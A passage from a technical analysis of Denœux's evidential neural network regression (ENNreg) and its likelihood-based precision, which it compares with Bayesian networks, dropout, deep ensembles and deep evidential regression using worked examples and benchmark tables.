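The two are proportional because both calculations average the same likelihood curve over the noise. The Bayesian calculation first rescales the curve to an area of 1, and the possibilistic one rescales it to a height of 1. The constant √(2π/h) is the area under the relative likelihood.

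So the Bayesian prediction and the GRFN start from the same two numbers, σ² and 1/h, but the Bayesian prediction adds them while the GRFN keeps them separate. A total of 1.25 may come from σ² = 1 and h = 4, in which case more data could remove a fifth of it, or from σ² = 0.25 and h = 1, in which case more data could remove four fifths. But a Bayesian program can print both terms before adding them, so the GRFN contains no information that the Bayesian calculation lacks.

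The intervals do differ. The table assumes σ² = 1, and the coverage figures are averages over repeated samples.

| | n = 4 | n = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision h | 4 | 25 |
| Bayesian predictive variance σ² + 1/h | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Belief in ȳ ± 2 | 0.807 | 0.917 |
| Bayesian probability of ȳ ± 2 | 0.926 | 0.950 |
| Plausibility of ȳ ± 2 | 0.988 | 0.974 |
| 90% interval that ignores the error in ȳ | ±1.64 (covers 85.9%) | ±1.64 (covers 89.3%) |
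| 90% Bayesian interval | ±1.84 (covers 90%) | ±1.68 (covers 90%) |
| 90% belief interval | ±2.36 (covers 96.5%) | ±1.91 (covers 93.9%) |

The Bayesian probability always lies between the belief and the plausibility here, because the possibility of a large error in ȳ exceeds its Bayesian probability. For an error of more than two standard errors, the possibility is 0.135 and the probability is 0.046. The higher possibility also makes the belief intervals wider than necessary, whereas the flat-prior intervals have exactly the right coverage. Denœux reports that the new method allows conservative predictions for networks. In this simple case the predictions are conservative because of how belief and plausibility are defined, so their conservatism isn't evidence that the method has detected any extra ignorance.

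Someone who has a real probabilistic prior can combine it with the relative likelihood by the product-intersection rule, which according to Denœux gives the usual Bayesian posterior. This requires soft normalization, which weights each possible value of the prior by the height of its product with the relative likelihood. Because the prior is a random exact point, that height is the relative likelihood at the point, so the weighting is Bayes' theorem. Hard normalization, which ENNreg uses, would leave the prior unchanged whatever the data.

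### From one mean to a network

For regression, Denœux uses one network for the mean, μ(x; w), and another for the standard deviation, σ(x; v), with weights w and v. The prediction equation is

Y = μ(x; w) + σ(x; v)U.

An exact calculation would have to search over all the weights for every possible outcome. Denœux's approximation goes as follows:

1. Train both networks to find the weights ŵ and v̂ with the highest likelihood.
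2. Compute the observed information matrix J, which contains the second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood at those weights. It measures how quickly the likelihood falls as the weights move away from their best values.
3. Write θ for all the weights together and approximate their relative likelihood by exp(−½(θ − θ̂)ᵀJ(θ − θ̂)), a bell-shaped possibility distribution in many dimensions.
4. Linearise the mean network: μ(x; w) ≈ μ(x; ŵ) + gᵀ(w − ŵ). The gradient g lists how fast the predicted mean changes with each weight.

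Many different changes to the weights would shift the predicted mean by the same amount z. The one that costs the least likelihood has relative likelihood exp(−z² / (2gᵀJ⁻¹g)), where J now stands for the block that concerns the mean network. If we ignore uncertainty about the variance for the moment, the precision is therefore

h(x) = 1 / (gᵀJ⁻¹g).

The single normal mean is a special case, with g = 1 and J = n/σ². The link to Bayes also holds for the network. With a flat prior on the weights, the same two approximations give a normal predictive distribution with variance σ²(x) + 1/h(x), whose density is proportional to the GRFN's contour. Bayesians call this a linearised Laplace approximation.

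Even if the model is right and data are plentiful, the relative likelihood of the true weights is typically about e^(−p/2) for p weights. For 92 weights this is about 10⁻²⁰, so the possibility distribution almost rules out the true weights. Taking the highest relative likelihood, instead of adding up over all the weights, avoids this problem for a single prediction, because some other weights that give the true mean have a far higher relative likelihood. It would not avoid the problem for statements about many predictions at once.

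### Uncertainty about the variance

The standard deviation network has uncertain weights too. Denœux linearises it in the same way, and its error enters the prediction multiplied by the noise value u. If J separates into a block for each network, the precision for a given u satisfies

1/h_u = g_μᵀJ_μ⁻¹g_μ + u² g_σᵀJ_σ⁻¹g_σ.

The subscripts μ and σ refer to the two networks. An error in the standard deviation has no effect when the noise u is zero, and its effect grows as u moves away from zero. For n normal measurements with unknown mean and standard deviation, 1/h_u = (σ²/n)(1 + u²/2). If n = 25 and the estimated σ is 1, the precision h_u is 25 at u = 0, 16.7 at u = ±1 and 8.3 at u = ±2.

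A GRFN has only one precision, so Denœux approximates the result by a GRFN with a fixed h. Using the value of h at u = 0 would overstate the belief in wide intervals, such as those at the 95% or 99% level, because the bell curves in the tails are wider than this value implies.

The bell-shaped approximation in step 3 is also less accurate for a standard deviation than for a mean. With four measurements and the mean fixed at its estimate, a standard deviation twice the estimated one has a relative likelihood of 0.28. The approximation gives 0.018 if the parameter is σ and 0.15 if it is log σ. The exact relative likelihood is the same either way, which is an advantage over a flat prior that the approximation partly loses. Denœux considers the approximation often good enough for large samples or weakly nonlinear models, and suggests simulation when no formula is available.

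Training both networks together can also mix the two kinds of uncertainty before anyone computes J. In the likelihood, a case's influence on the mean is proportional to 1/σ²(x). If the mean network fits some region badly, the variance network can raise the variance there, which reduces the influence of those cases and makes the fit less likely to improve. The error from the poor fit then counts as aleatory uncertainty. *Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties* (2025) proposes training a mean network first, then a variance network and finally a probabilistic network.

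### What the experiments found

The published evidence for the method is still thin. Denœux describes the 2024 experiments as preliminary and says they suggest that the approximations are very accurate. An accurate approximation is close to the theory's exact result, but intervals based on that result may still have the wrong coverage.

In the July 2026 lecture, Denœux applied the method to a dataset of 133 measurements of head acceleration in simulated motorcycle accidents. The mean network had 20 hidden units and the standard deviation network had 10. With one hidden layer each and the usual constant terms, the two networks have 92 weights in total. Denœux plotted the belief intervals at the 50% and 95% levels but gave no coverage figures.

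Another experiment tested whether the precisions help to combine networks of unequal quality. Denœux trained one network on 60% of the data and another on 10%, and combined their predictions by the product-intersection rule. He compared the root mean squared error of the combination with that of each network alone and that of the plain average of their predictions, over ten random divisions of the data into training, validation and test sets. The caption mentions five datasets, but the lecture shows only Boston, Energy and Airfoil. It gives the errors only as box plots, with axes from 0.4 to 0.8 for Boston, 0.15 to 0.35 for Energy and 0.3 to 0.6 for Airfoil.

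In the simplest case, one source has 60 normal measurements and the other has 10 separate ones, all with σ² = 1. Their GRFNs for the next measurement have precisions of 60 and 10.

| Method | Weight on the larger sample's mean | Variance | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all 70 measurements | 0.86 | 1 | 70 |
| Combine the predictions, hard normalization | 0.86 | 0.76 | 70 |
| Combine the predictions, soft normalization | 0.52 | 0.51 | 70 |
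| Plain average of the two means | 0.50 | – | – |

Pooling is the right answer here. Hard normalization gives the right mean, but soft normalization barely improves on the plain average. The lecture doesn't specify which version produced the results, although the choice could determine whether the combination beats the average.

Both versions understate the variance because they treat the centres of the two GRFNs as independent. The two sources predict the same future measurement, so they share its noise. If we give both centres the same noise value u, either version reproduces the pooled answer exactly. Combining the relative likelihoods before making a prediction also works. This is easy for a single mean, but two separately trained networks may have entirely different weights, which makes their likelihoods hard to combine after the bell-shaped approximation.

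Root mean squared error cannot reveal this defect, because it depends only on the predicted mean. The plain average is also easy to beat. In the example, its estimate of θ has a mean squared error of 0.029, compared with 0.017 for the larger sample alone and 0.014 for the pooled data. A harder test would compare the combination with a network trained on both portions of the data and measure the coverage of the combination's intervals.

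### Large networks

With p weights, J has p² entries, and the time to invert it grows roughly as p³. This is trivial for the 92 weights of the motorcycle networks. For a million weights, J has 10¹² entries, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Engineers can restrict the calculation to the last layer, but this leaves out uncertainty about the weights in the other layers. If there are far fewer training cases than weights, they can also rearrange a simplified version of the problem so that the matrix to invert has one row per case.

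Large networks also tend to have a singular J, which has no inverse. A single hidden unit with no influence on the output makes J singular, because the unit's incoming weights can change without affecting the likelihood. J is also normally singular when there are more weights than cases. If J includes only the gradients of the predictions, as common approximations do, 1,000 cases can provide information about at most 1,000 independent directions in the space of the mean network's weights. With a million weights, they provide none about at least 999,000 directions.

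In possibility theory, a prediction that depends on such a direction has precision 0. Suppose 25 cases with σ² = 1 determine a weight w₁ but provide no information about w₂, so J is 25 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. A prediction of w₁ alone has precision 25. A prediction of w₁ + w₂ has precision 0, because w₂ can take any value without lowering the likelihood. This is reasonable for two weights, but in a very large network it could make almost every new prediction vacuous.

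Numerical shortcuts change this answer. When a matrix has no inverse, software often substitutes a pseudo-inverse. Here that gives a precision of 25 for both predictions, which hides the ignorance about w₂. Another shortcut is to add a small constant τ to the diagonal of J. The precision for w₁ + w₂ is then 0.96 with τ = 1 and 0.01 with τ = 0.01, so it depends almost entirely on τ. Adding τ is equivalent to having evidence that the weights are small. A user can treat that evidence as a possibility distribution, which keeps the precision finite, or as a Bayesian prior, which makes it infinite. Either way, the method needs an assumption about the weights, which deriving the precision from the likelihood was meant to avoid.

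The calculation can also fail at the first step, because the likelihood has no maximum to divide by if the predicted variance shrinks towards zero at an isolated outcome. Stopping training early avoids this, but the weights are then usually not at a maximum, and J may imply that moving them would raise the relative likelihood above 1.

### Wrong models

The precision n/σ² is valid only if the measurements are independent, so entering each measurement twice wrongly doubles the precision. Statisticians can correct J for some errors of this kind if they know which records belong together.

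A model of the wrong shape is harder to correct. Suppose outcomes average x² with a noise variance of 1, and 50 training inputs are at −1 and 50 at 1. A straight line fits these data well and predicts about 1 everywhere. The precision derived from the likelihood is 100/(1 + x²), which is 50 at the training inputs and 100 at x = 0, in the middle of the gap. The true average there is 0, but the lower and upper expectations are about 0.87 and 1.13. Collecting 10,000 cases at the same two inputs would narrow this range to between 0.99 and 1.01 but leave the error as large as before. The likelihood gives a high precision because the data determine the line very well. ENNreg's precision can fall in such a gap because it depends on the distance to the prototypes.

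A neural network can fit curves, unlike a linear model, but its precision still depends on its form. If the hidden units are sigmoid functions, they level off for extreme inputs, so the gradient g stops changing far from the data. The precision then settles at a positive value as the input moves farther away, unless J leaves the prediction undetermined.

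## How does the approach compare with Bayesian networks and ensembles?

The likelihood method starts from one trained network and calculates how far its weights could change before the fit to the data gets worse. Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles instead use many networks that all fit the data, and measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the networks' predictions disagree. Deep evidential regression trains a single network to output both kinds of uncertainty directly.

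### Splitting the variance

Suppose M networks each predict a normal distribution for the same input, and network m predicts mean μ_m and variance σ_m². Pick one of the networks at random and draw an outcome from its distribution. The expected outcome is the average of the means, μ̄. The expected square of a draw from network m is σ_m² + μ_m², so the variance of the outcome is

Var(Y) = (1/M) Σ (σ_m² + μ_m²) − μ̄² = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)².

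The total variance is therefore the mean of the variances plus the variance of the means. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) describe the usual interpretation, in which the first term is aleatory uncertainty and the second is epistemic.

For example, three networks predict that a patient will stay in hospital for 9, 10 and 14 days, with variances of 1, 1 and 2. The average prediction is 11 days.

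Aleatory: (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33

Epistemic: ((−2)² + (−1)² + 3²)/3 = 4.67

The total is 6, and 78% of it comes from disagreement between the networks.

If three ENNreg prototypes made the same predictions with equal shares of the precision, the combined mean would also be 11, but the variance would be (1 + 1 + 2)/9 = 0.44, which does not include the disagreement between the predictions. The disagreement would not affect the precision h(x) either, because h(x) depends only on the prototypes' own precisions and their distances from the input.

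The variance split has a blind spot, because its epistemic part depends only on the means. If two networks both predict 10 days, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 9, the split gives an aleatory variance of 5 and an epistemic variance of 0. Yet the networks disagree ninefold about the noise. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) therefore adds a split based on entropy:

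entropy of the averaged distribution = average entropy of the networks' distributions + mutual information.

Here the epistemic part is the mutual information, which measures how much the outcome depends on which network one picks. It is zero only if all the networks predict the same distribution.

Both splits require the user to keep the networks' predictions separate. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) points out that the same disagreement between networks counts as epistemic uncertainty if the question is which network to use, but as aleatory uncertainty if the ensemble is a single predictor with one mixed distribution. The deep ensemble method, as Denœux describes it, replaces the mixture with one normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. In the hospital example, that distribution has mean 11 and variance 6, and a user who receives only those two numbers can't recover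 the 4.67.

### Bayesian networks and dropout

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. The engineer chooses a prior, and the training data turn it into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data well. The prediction averages over all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows and the variance of the means shrinks.

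Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of useful size. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a separate normal distribution for each weight. Giving each weight a mean and a variance doubles the number of parameters. To make a prediction, the software draws several sets of weights, runs the network once with each and applies the variance split.

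Probabilistic backpropagation also gives every weight a normal distribution, but it passes a mean and a variance from layer to layer instead of using random draws. For example, suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs 1 and 3, and the weights have means 2 and 1 and variances 0.1 and 0.2. Its output has mean 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 and variance 0.1 × 1² + 0.2 × 3² = 1.9. The method approximates this output by a normal distribution and continues to the next layer, so one forward pass gives the epistemic variance of the prediction. In the original version, a single noise variance for all inputs represents aleatory uncertainty.

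Monte Carlo dropout is easier to add to an existing network. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on during prediction, runs the same input through the network many times, and uses the variance of the outputs to estimate epistemic uncertainty. According to *CLEAR* (2025), the original method did not model aleatory uncertainty explicitly, but a later version did.

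The dropout rate directly affects the uncertainty estimate. Suppose a unit adds 2 to the prediction without dropout. With dropout rate p, the software switches the unit off with probability p and otherwise multiplies its contribution by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average at 2. The resulting variance is 4p/(1 − p), which is 0.44 at a rate of 10% and 4 at 50%. The formula doesn't include the number of training cases, so more data can reduce this variance only by changing the weights or the engineer's choice of rate. Gillis and Trappenberg list this sensitivity among the method's weaknesses, since the rate also controls how strongly dropout limits overfitting. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) questions whether dropout is accurate enough to separate the two uncertainties.

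Variational inference and dropout also tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Large networks can fit the same data with very different sets of weights, separated by weights that fit poorly. Both approximations tend to stay close to one good set, so they miss how its predictions differ from those of the others. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from the posterior, approximates it more accurately but requires a great deal of computation.

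### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture and training data. Only their random seeds differ, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data (*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2025). The networks often end up with very different weights, which probably explains why ensembles have done better than approximate Bayesian networks in several benchmarks. Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the standard for judging other methods. They add that the advantage narrows when researchers calibrate the individual networks properly, and that a fair comparison would give every method the same computing budget.

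Relying on random seeds to make ensemble members differ is also a limitation. The simplest model estimates the average of four measurements with a known variance of 1. The seed doesn't affect the best estimate, so every member finds the same average and the epistemic variance is 0. The true variance of the error is 1/4, which the likelihood method would give as a precision of 4. An ensemble of straight lines also has an epistemic variance of 0 if each member is trained to the best fit. Training each member on a different random resample of the data would restore some disagreement, but the standard method doesn't do this.

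*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) proves that deep ensembles are equivalent to Bayesian networks whose prior is learned by making the data as probable as possible. If any prior is allowed, the learned one puts all its probability on the best-fitting weights, so no epistemic uncertainty remains when only one set of weights fits best. The theorem gives ensembles a Bayesian justification, but it does not show that disagreement among their networks is a good measure of how much data the networks have seen.

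Engineers commonly train five networks, whose predictions give a rough estimate of a variance. If the members' means are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1, the epistemic part of the split averages 0.8 and falls between 0.14 and 1.90 in 90% of cases. More members would reduce this scatter unless they are too similar. In a text classification experiment, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that five differently configured output heads on one network gave a better epistemic signal than fifteen identical ones.

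The size of the epistemic estimate can also be wrong. *CLEAR* discusses a 2022 regression experiment in which an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty rose and fell in the right places but was far too small, while its aleatory uncertainty was nearly the right size. The standard split adds the two, so it cannot correct such an imbalance. Denœux found a similar problem in ENNreg, whose precision was too low on some datasets and too high on another.

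### Deep evidential regression

Alexander Amini and colleagues introduced deep evidential regression in 2020. The network assumes that the outcome has a normal distribution whose mean μ and variance σ² are both unknown, and it outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, that describe a probability distribution over them:

σ² has an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β

μ, given σ², has a normal distribution with mean γ and variance σ²/ν.

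Together these form a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, a standard choice in Bayesian statistics because it keeps the formulas short. If α is above 1, the outputs are

Prediction: γ

Aleatory: expected value of σ² = β/(α − 1)

Epistemic: variance of μ = β/(ν(α − 1)).

With γ = 11, ν = 0.286, α = 3 and β = 2.67, the aleatory variance is 1.33 and the epistemic variance is 4.67, the same as for the three networks. The epistemic variance always equals the aleatory variance divided by ν, so ν acts like a number of observations. A GRFN based on n measurements has h = n/σ², so ν corresponds to hσ².

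In this method, however, ν is learned in training rather than counted. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the outcome, averaged over the possible values of μ and σ², plus a penalty |y − γ|(2ν + α) that discourages high values of ν and α where the prediction is wrong. Critics dispute whether such training can give ν its intended meaning.

### Disagreement, distance and cost

Ensembles and Bayesian networks estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among several models' predictions, whereas ENNreg estimates it from the distance between the input and learned prototypes. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) draws the same contrast between methods based on ensemble diversity and those based on distance or density.

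Ensemble disagreement and ENNreg's distance-based precision fail in different circumstances. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to outcomes that average x², the members of an ensemble would agree on a wrong prediction in the gap, whereas ENNreg's precision could fall there. But if the outcomes do lie on a straight line, the members' agreement would be justified and a warning based on distance would be unnecessary. Distance also depends on which inputs the network includes and how it scales them, while disagreement reflects what the networks have learned about which inputs matter.

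Deep evidential regression uses neither signal. The network outputs its estimate of epistemic uncertainty directly, so the estimate far from the training data depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

Gillis and Trappenberg compare the computing requirements of several of these methods with those of a single network. In the table below, S is the number of random draws per prediction and M is the number of networks in the ensemble.

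| Method | Source of the epistemic estimate | Training runs | Forward passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational Bayesian network | Disagreement between sampled weights | 1, at about twice the cost | S |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | Variances of the weights | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Disagreement between random subsets of units | 1 | S, often 50 |
| Deep ensemble | Disagreement between networks | M, often 5 | M |
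| Deep evidential regression | Learned output ν, with α and β | 1 | 1 |
| ENNreg | Distance from prototypes | 1 | 1 |

The table leaves out tuning. Denœux tuned ENNreg's penalties ξ and ρ by five-fold cross-validation, which trains five networks for every pair of values. Trying 25 pairs would take 125 training runs, compared with five for an ensemble of five networks with fixed settings. The other methods also have settings to tune, such as the dropout rate.

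Extra training time hardly matters for small tables of data. Denœux's training runs took an average of 2.6 seconds for the Boston house prices and 20.5 seconds for Airfoil, a dataset on aircraft noise, so five Airfoil runs would take less than two minutes. The extra runs matter much more for a network that takes weeks to train, although nobody has shown that ENNreg's prototypes would work well at that size.

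### The benchmark on six datasets

Denœux compared ENNreg with four other methods on six small tabular datasets, using root mean squared (RMS) error and NLL. Lower values are better for both measures. ENNreg's scores are averages over 20 random splits into training and test data, while the other methods' scores come from the papers that introduced them. In the tables, PBP stands for probabilistic backpropagation and DER for deep evidential regression.

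RMS error:

| Dataset | ENNreg | PBP | Dropout | Ensemble | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.87 | 3.01 | 2.97 | 3.28 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 1.06 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 2.09 | 2.06 |
| Concrete | 5.10 | 5.67 | 5.23 | 6.03 | 5.85 |
| Yacht | 0.44 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.58 | 1.57 |
| Wine | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

NLL:

| Dataset | ENNreg | PBP | Dropout | Ensemble | DER | Constant variance |
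|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.53 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.41 | 2.35 | 2.47 |
| Energy | 1.14 | 2.04 | 1.99 | 1.38 | 1.39 | 1.48 |
| Concrete | 3.38 | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.06 | 3.01 | 3.05 |
| Yacht | 0.13 | 1.63 | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| Wine | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| kin8nm (robot arm) | −1.19 | −0.90 | −0.95 | −1.20 | −1.24 | −1.11 |

ENNreg has the lowest average error on every dataset except Wine, although its lead on Boston is within statistical noise. It also has the best NLL on Energy and Yacht, by a wide margin on Yacht. Its NLL is the worst of the five methods on Concrete and the second worst on Boston, where only PBP is worse.

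The last column of the NLL table is a reference that Denœux did not include. It gives the NLL that ENNreg's predictions would have if every case had the same variance, equal to the squared RMS error on the test data, which works out to ½ ln(2π) + ½ + ln(RMS). Although this constant variance is calculated from the test errors themselves, a useful variance estimate should normally achieve a lower NLL, because the estimated variance can be small for easy cases and large for hard ones. ENNreg's NLL is clearly lower than the reference on Energy and Yacht but higher on Concrete and Boston. The ensembles' NLL is lower on all six datasets than it would be with a constant variance based on their own errors.

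On the Concrete dataset, ENNreg predicts the outcome more accurately than any other method compared, but it estimates its own errors poorly. This agrees with the calibration plots, where its intervals were too narrow.

### What the benchmark can't show

ENNreg's NLL uses only the mean and variance, not the precision h(x), so the benchmark doesn't test the epistemic output. The benchmark also compares different quantities, since a deep ensemble's score uses its total variance, which would be 6 in the hospital example, while ENNreg's score uses only σ²(x), the aleatory part. This difference could explain some of ENNreg's weakness on Concrete.

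Using σ²(x) + 1/h(x) as the variance would make the score depend on the precision. The likelihood method and Bayesian inference with a flat prior both give this total variance. Denœux does not report such a score. This score would penalise a precision that is too high or too low on ordinary test cases, but random test sets contain few unusual inputs, for which the precision matters most.

The older scores of the competing methods also make ENNreg's largest leads hard to interpret. Denœux ran eight standard regression methods himself on ten datasets. One of them, an ordinary neural network with a single hidden layer and no epistemic output, had an average error of 0.95 on Energy and 0.50 on Yacht, compared with 1.66 and 1.02 for the best of the four uncertainty methods. An ordinary network with well-chosen settings thus removes most of ENNreg's lead, which probably reflects how the earlier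 researchers built and trained their networks more than how they handled uncertainty.

The Energy dataset has more than one possible outcome, and Denœux predicted the one labelled Y2. The comparison on this dataset is fair only if the earlier papers also predicted Y2.

The margins of error also seem inconsistent. Denœux's table gives a standard error of 1.00 for the ensemble's RMS error on Boston, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 for the other methods. The ensemble figure is probably a standard deviation across the random splits. Dividing it by √20 gives 0.22, which is close to the others.

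The comparison with the eight standard methods is more reliable because Denœux ran all of them himself. ENNreg was among the best on seven of the ten datasets. Random forests, which average many decision trees, did better on Concrete (4.64 against 5.10) and Wine (0.56 against 0.63), and the ordinary neural network did better on Concrete (4.82) and kin8nm (0.07 against 0.08). These results show that ENNreg predicts well, but they don't measure how good its uncertainty estimates are.

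### Do the rivals keep the two uncertainties apart?

A low NLL requires a good total variance, however a method divides it into aleatory and epistemic parts. Other benchmarks test how well methods separate the two, mostly for classifiers. According to *VOLTA* (2026), a 2022 comparison of ensembles, dropout and two related methods found that ensembles separated them best. More recent work has examined how well the best methods do this.

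One common test is whether the aleatory and epistemic estimates rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 19 methods on image classification. For the 12 methods that allow the entropy split, the rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A correlation of 1 would mean that both estimates put the images in the same order. In regression, *HybridFlow* (2025) found a strong negative correlation on the Energy dataset for a network trained with the ordinary NLL.

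But correlation alone doesn't prove that a method has failed. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that ambiguous photographs may also be rare in the training data, in which case both uncertainties really are high for the same images. Mucsányi and colleagues had estimated this unavoidable correlation on ImageNet at no more than 0.45, which leaves much of the observed correlation unexplained.

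De Jong and colleagues, whose benchmark has a February 2026 version, changed one kind of uncertainty at a time:

- They trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data. The epistemic estimate should fall as the data increase, and the aleatory estimate should stay the same.
- They gave between 0% and 100% of the training cases random labels. The aleatory estimate should rise with the share of random labels, and the epistemic estimate should stay the same.

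In each of the two experiments, they measured the correlation of both estimates with the loss of accuracy. Ideally, the estimate that should respond has a correlation of 1 and the other has a correlation of 0. Their score is the average deviation from these four targets, so 0 is perfect. A method that reported its total uncertainty as both estimates would score about (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, so 0.5 is a natural baseline for no separation.

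The table gives the averages over two image datasets, one dataset of wine measurements and one of brain signals. DropConnect disables random connections instead of whole units, and Flipout is a form of variational inference.

| Method | Variance split | Entropy split |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| DropConnect | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Flipout | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Deep ensemble (10 networks) | 0.59 | 0.43 |

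All four methods did better than 0.5 with the entropy split, though none came close to 0, and none did better than 0.5 with the variance split. The poor results for the variance split don't carry over directly to regression, because the researchers applied the split to a classifier's internal scores and then converted the results into class probabilities.

The aleatory estimate was the less reliable of the two. It generally rose as the training set grew, although the labels were no noisier. In regression, too, scarce data can make outcomes look less noisy than they are. If a network fits a mean and a variance to n outcomes at one input, the fitted variance averages (n − 1)/n of the true variance, which is half for two outcomes and 99% for a hundred.

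An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet gave the clearest result. Its epistemic estimate barely correlated with the accuracy lost to random labels (0.015), but its aleatory estimate correlated strongly with the accuracy lost to smaller training sets (0.947 in absolute value). A user could reasonably rely on the epistemic estimate to decide which kinds of case need more data, but not on the aleatory estimate to decide that more data won't help. The experiments measure averages over whole datasets, so even the epistemic estimate may be unreliable for an individual image.

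Pretraining made the separation worse. De Jong and colleagues took three copies of a network trained on ImageNet and trained each further on CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection. The score was 0.55, compared with 0.33 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. The epistemic estimates were very small because the copies had started from the same weights, so their predictions differed little. This matters in practice because engineers often start from a pretrained network to save time and data.

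Changes in data quality can blur the division between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty even without pretraining. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), a study of programs that outline the hippocampus in brain scans, notes that a poor scan contains more noise, which is aleatory. But if the programs were trained on better scans, a poor one is also unfamiliar, which adds epistemic uncertainty, and their outlines may differ.

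Neither benchmark included ENNreg, but one result from Mucsányi and colleagues gives some support to its general design. They took the epistemic estimate from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, and the aleatory estimate from an ordinary classifier's probabilities. The correlation between the two estimates was only 0.15. ENNreg likewise bases h(x) on distance and has separate parameters for the noise. However, the Mahalanobis method had an advantage because the researchers had tuned it on the same kinds of distorted image that they used to test its epistemic estimate. Another method based on the density of internal features did worst on that test.

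## Does the precision output really measure lack of knowledge?

The benchmarks on separating the two uncertainties did not include ENNreg, but much of how its precision h(x) behaves can be worked out from its formulas. A measure of knowledge should be lower far from the training data, rise as the dataset grows, and not fall just because outcomes are noisy. The table shows how ENNreg's precision and the precision that Denœux derives from the likelihood fare on these three tests.

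| Test | ENNreg | Likelihood-based precision |
|---|---|---|
| Falls away from the data | Yes, by construction | Depends on the model |
| Rises with more data | Nothing in the loss makes it rise | Yes, in proportion to the number of cases |
| Ignores noise | No, though hσ² roughly does | No, though hσ² does |

### Distance, sample size and noise

ENNreg passes the distance test because h(x) tends to zero as the input moves away from all the prototypes.

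For the sample-size test, suppose a hospital trains ENNreg on 300 records, then adds 300 new patients whose records and outcomes happen to match the first 300 exactly. ENNreg minimises the average loss, which is the same for 600 cases as for 300, and its two penalties don't depend on the number of cases. So the best parameters are the same, and h(x) doesn't change. The likelihood-based precision doubles, as it should, because the new patients are real evidence. In the July 2026 lecture, Denœux describes the uncertainty in the prototype approach as learned "from geometry and loss", and says the likelihood approach is often easier to justify statistically.

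In Denœux's simulation with 300 training cases, the noise rose steadily with x, while the precision first rose and then fell. Scarce data cannot explain the fall, because the inputs were uniform between −2 and 2, so the data were about equally dense throughout. Denœux attributes it to the growing errors, since minimising the loss gives a lower precision where errors are larger.

The precision h should fall somewhat when outcomes are noisier, because noise makes an average harder to estimate. If h is the likelihood-based precision n/σ², it falls as σ² rises, but hσ² stays at n. A fairer test is therefore whether hσ² stays constant as the noise changes.

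### What sets the level of h?

The results in this subsection are derivations from the formulas for GRFNs and for ENNreg's loss, not published findings.

Take the small interval from y − ε to y + ε in the loss. A random centre M inside it gives it a necessity of 1 − exp(−ht²/2), where t is the distance from M to the nearer end point, and other centres give it none. If hε² is small, this is close to ht²/2. Let f be the normal density with mean μ and variance σ². It hardly changes over such a narrow interval, so averaging over both halves gives

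Bel ≈ 2f(y) ∫₀^ε (ht²/2) dt = f(y) · h · ε³/3.

An ordinary normal distribution gives the interval a probability of about 2εf(y). A finite precision multiplies this by hε²/6, which is 0.0003 when h = 18 and ε = 0.01.

The plausibility of the interval is close to the contour function pl(y). The loss for one case is therefore

L ≈ −λ ln f(y) − λ ln h − (1 − λ) ln pl(y) + a constant that contains ε.

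If the mean and variance are right, the average of −ln pl(y) over many outcomes is

½ ln(1 + hσ²) + hσ² / (2(1 + hσ²)).

At the usual setting of λ = 0.9, doubling h lowers the belief part of the loss by 0.62 and raises the plausibility part by at most 0.035 on average. Nothing in this range stops h from growing. The average loss has a minimum at a moderate precision only if λ is below one third, where

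(1 + hσ²)² = (1 − λ) / (1 − 3λ).

For λ = 0.2, this gives hσ² = 0.41.

While hε² is small, the half-width ε only adds a constant to the loss, so it doesn't change the best precision. But ε does determine how high the precision can go before raising it further stops reducing the loss. The belief can't exceed about 2εf(y), and it reaches half of that at a precision of about 6/ε², which is 60,000 for ε = 0.01.

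The penalty with coefficient ξ can stop h at a lower value. Multiplying all the prototypes' precisions by the same factor leaves the mean and variance unchanged, so we can find the factor that minimizes the total loss. With λ = 0.9, this factor makes the prototypes' average precision about 0.85/ξ, provided that hσ² is large and hε² is small. The average is therefore about 85 for ξ = 0.01 and 850 for ξ = 0.001.

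For a small interval, the shorter belief formula, which the published loss curves match, gives

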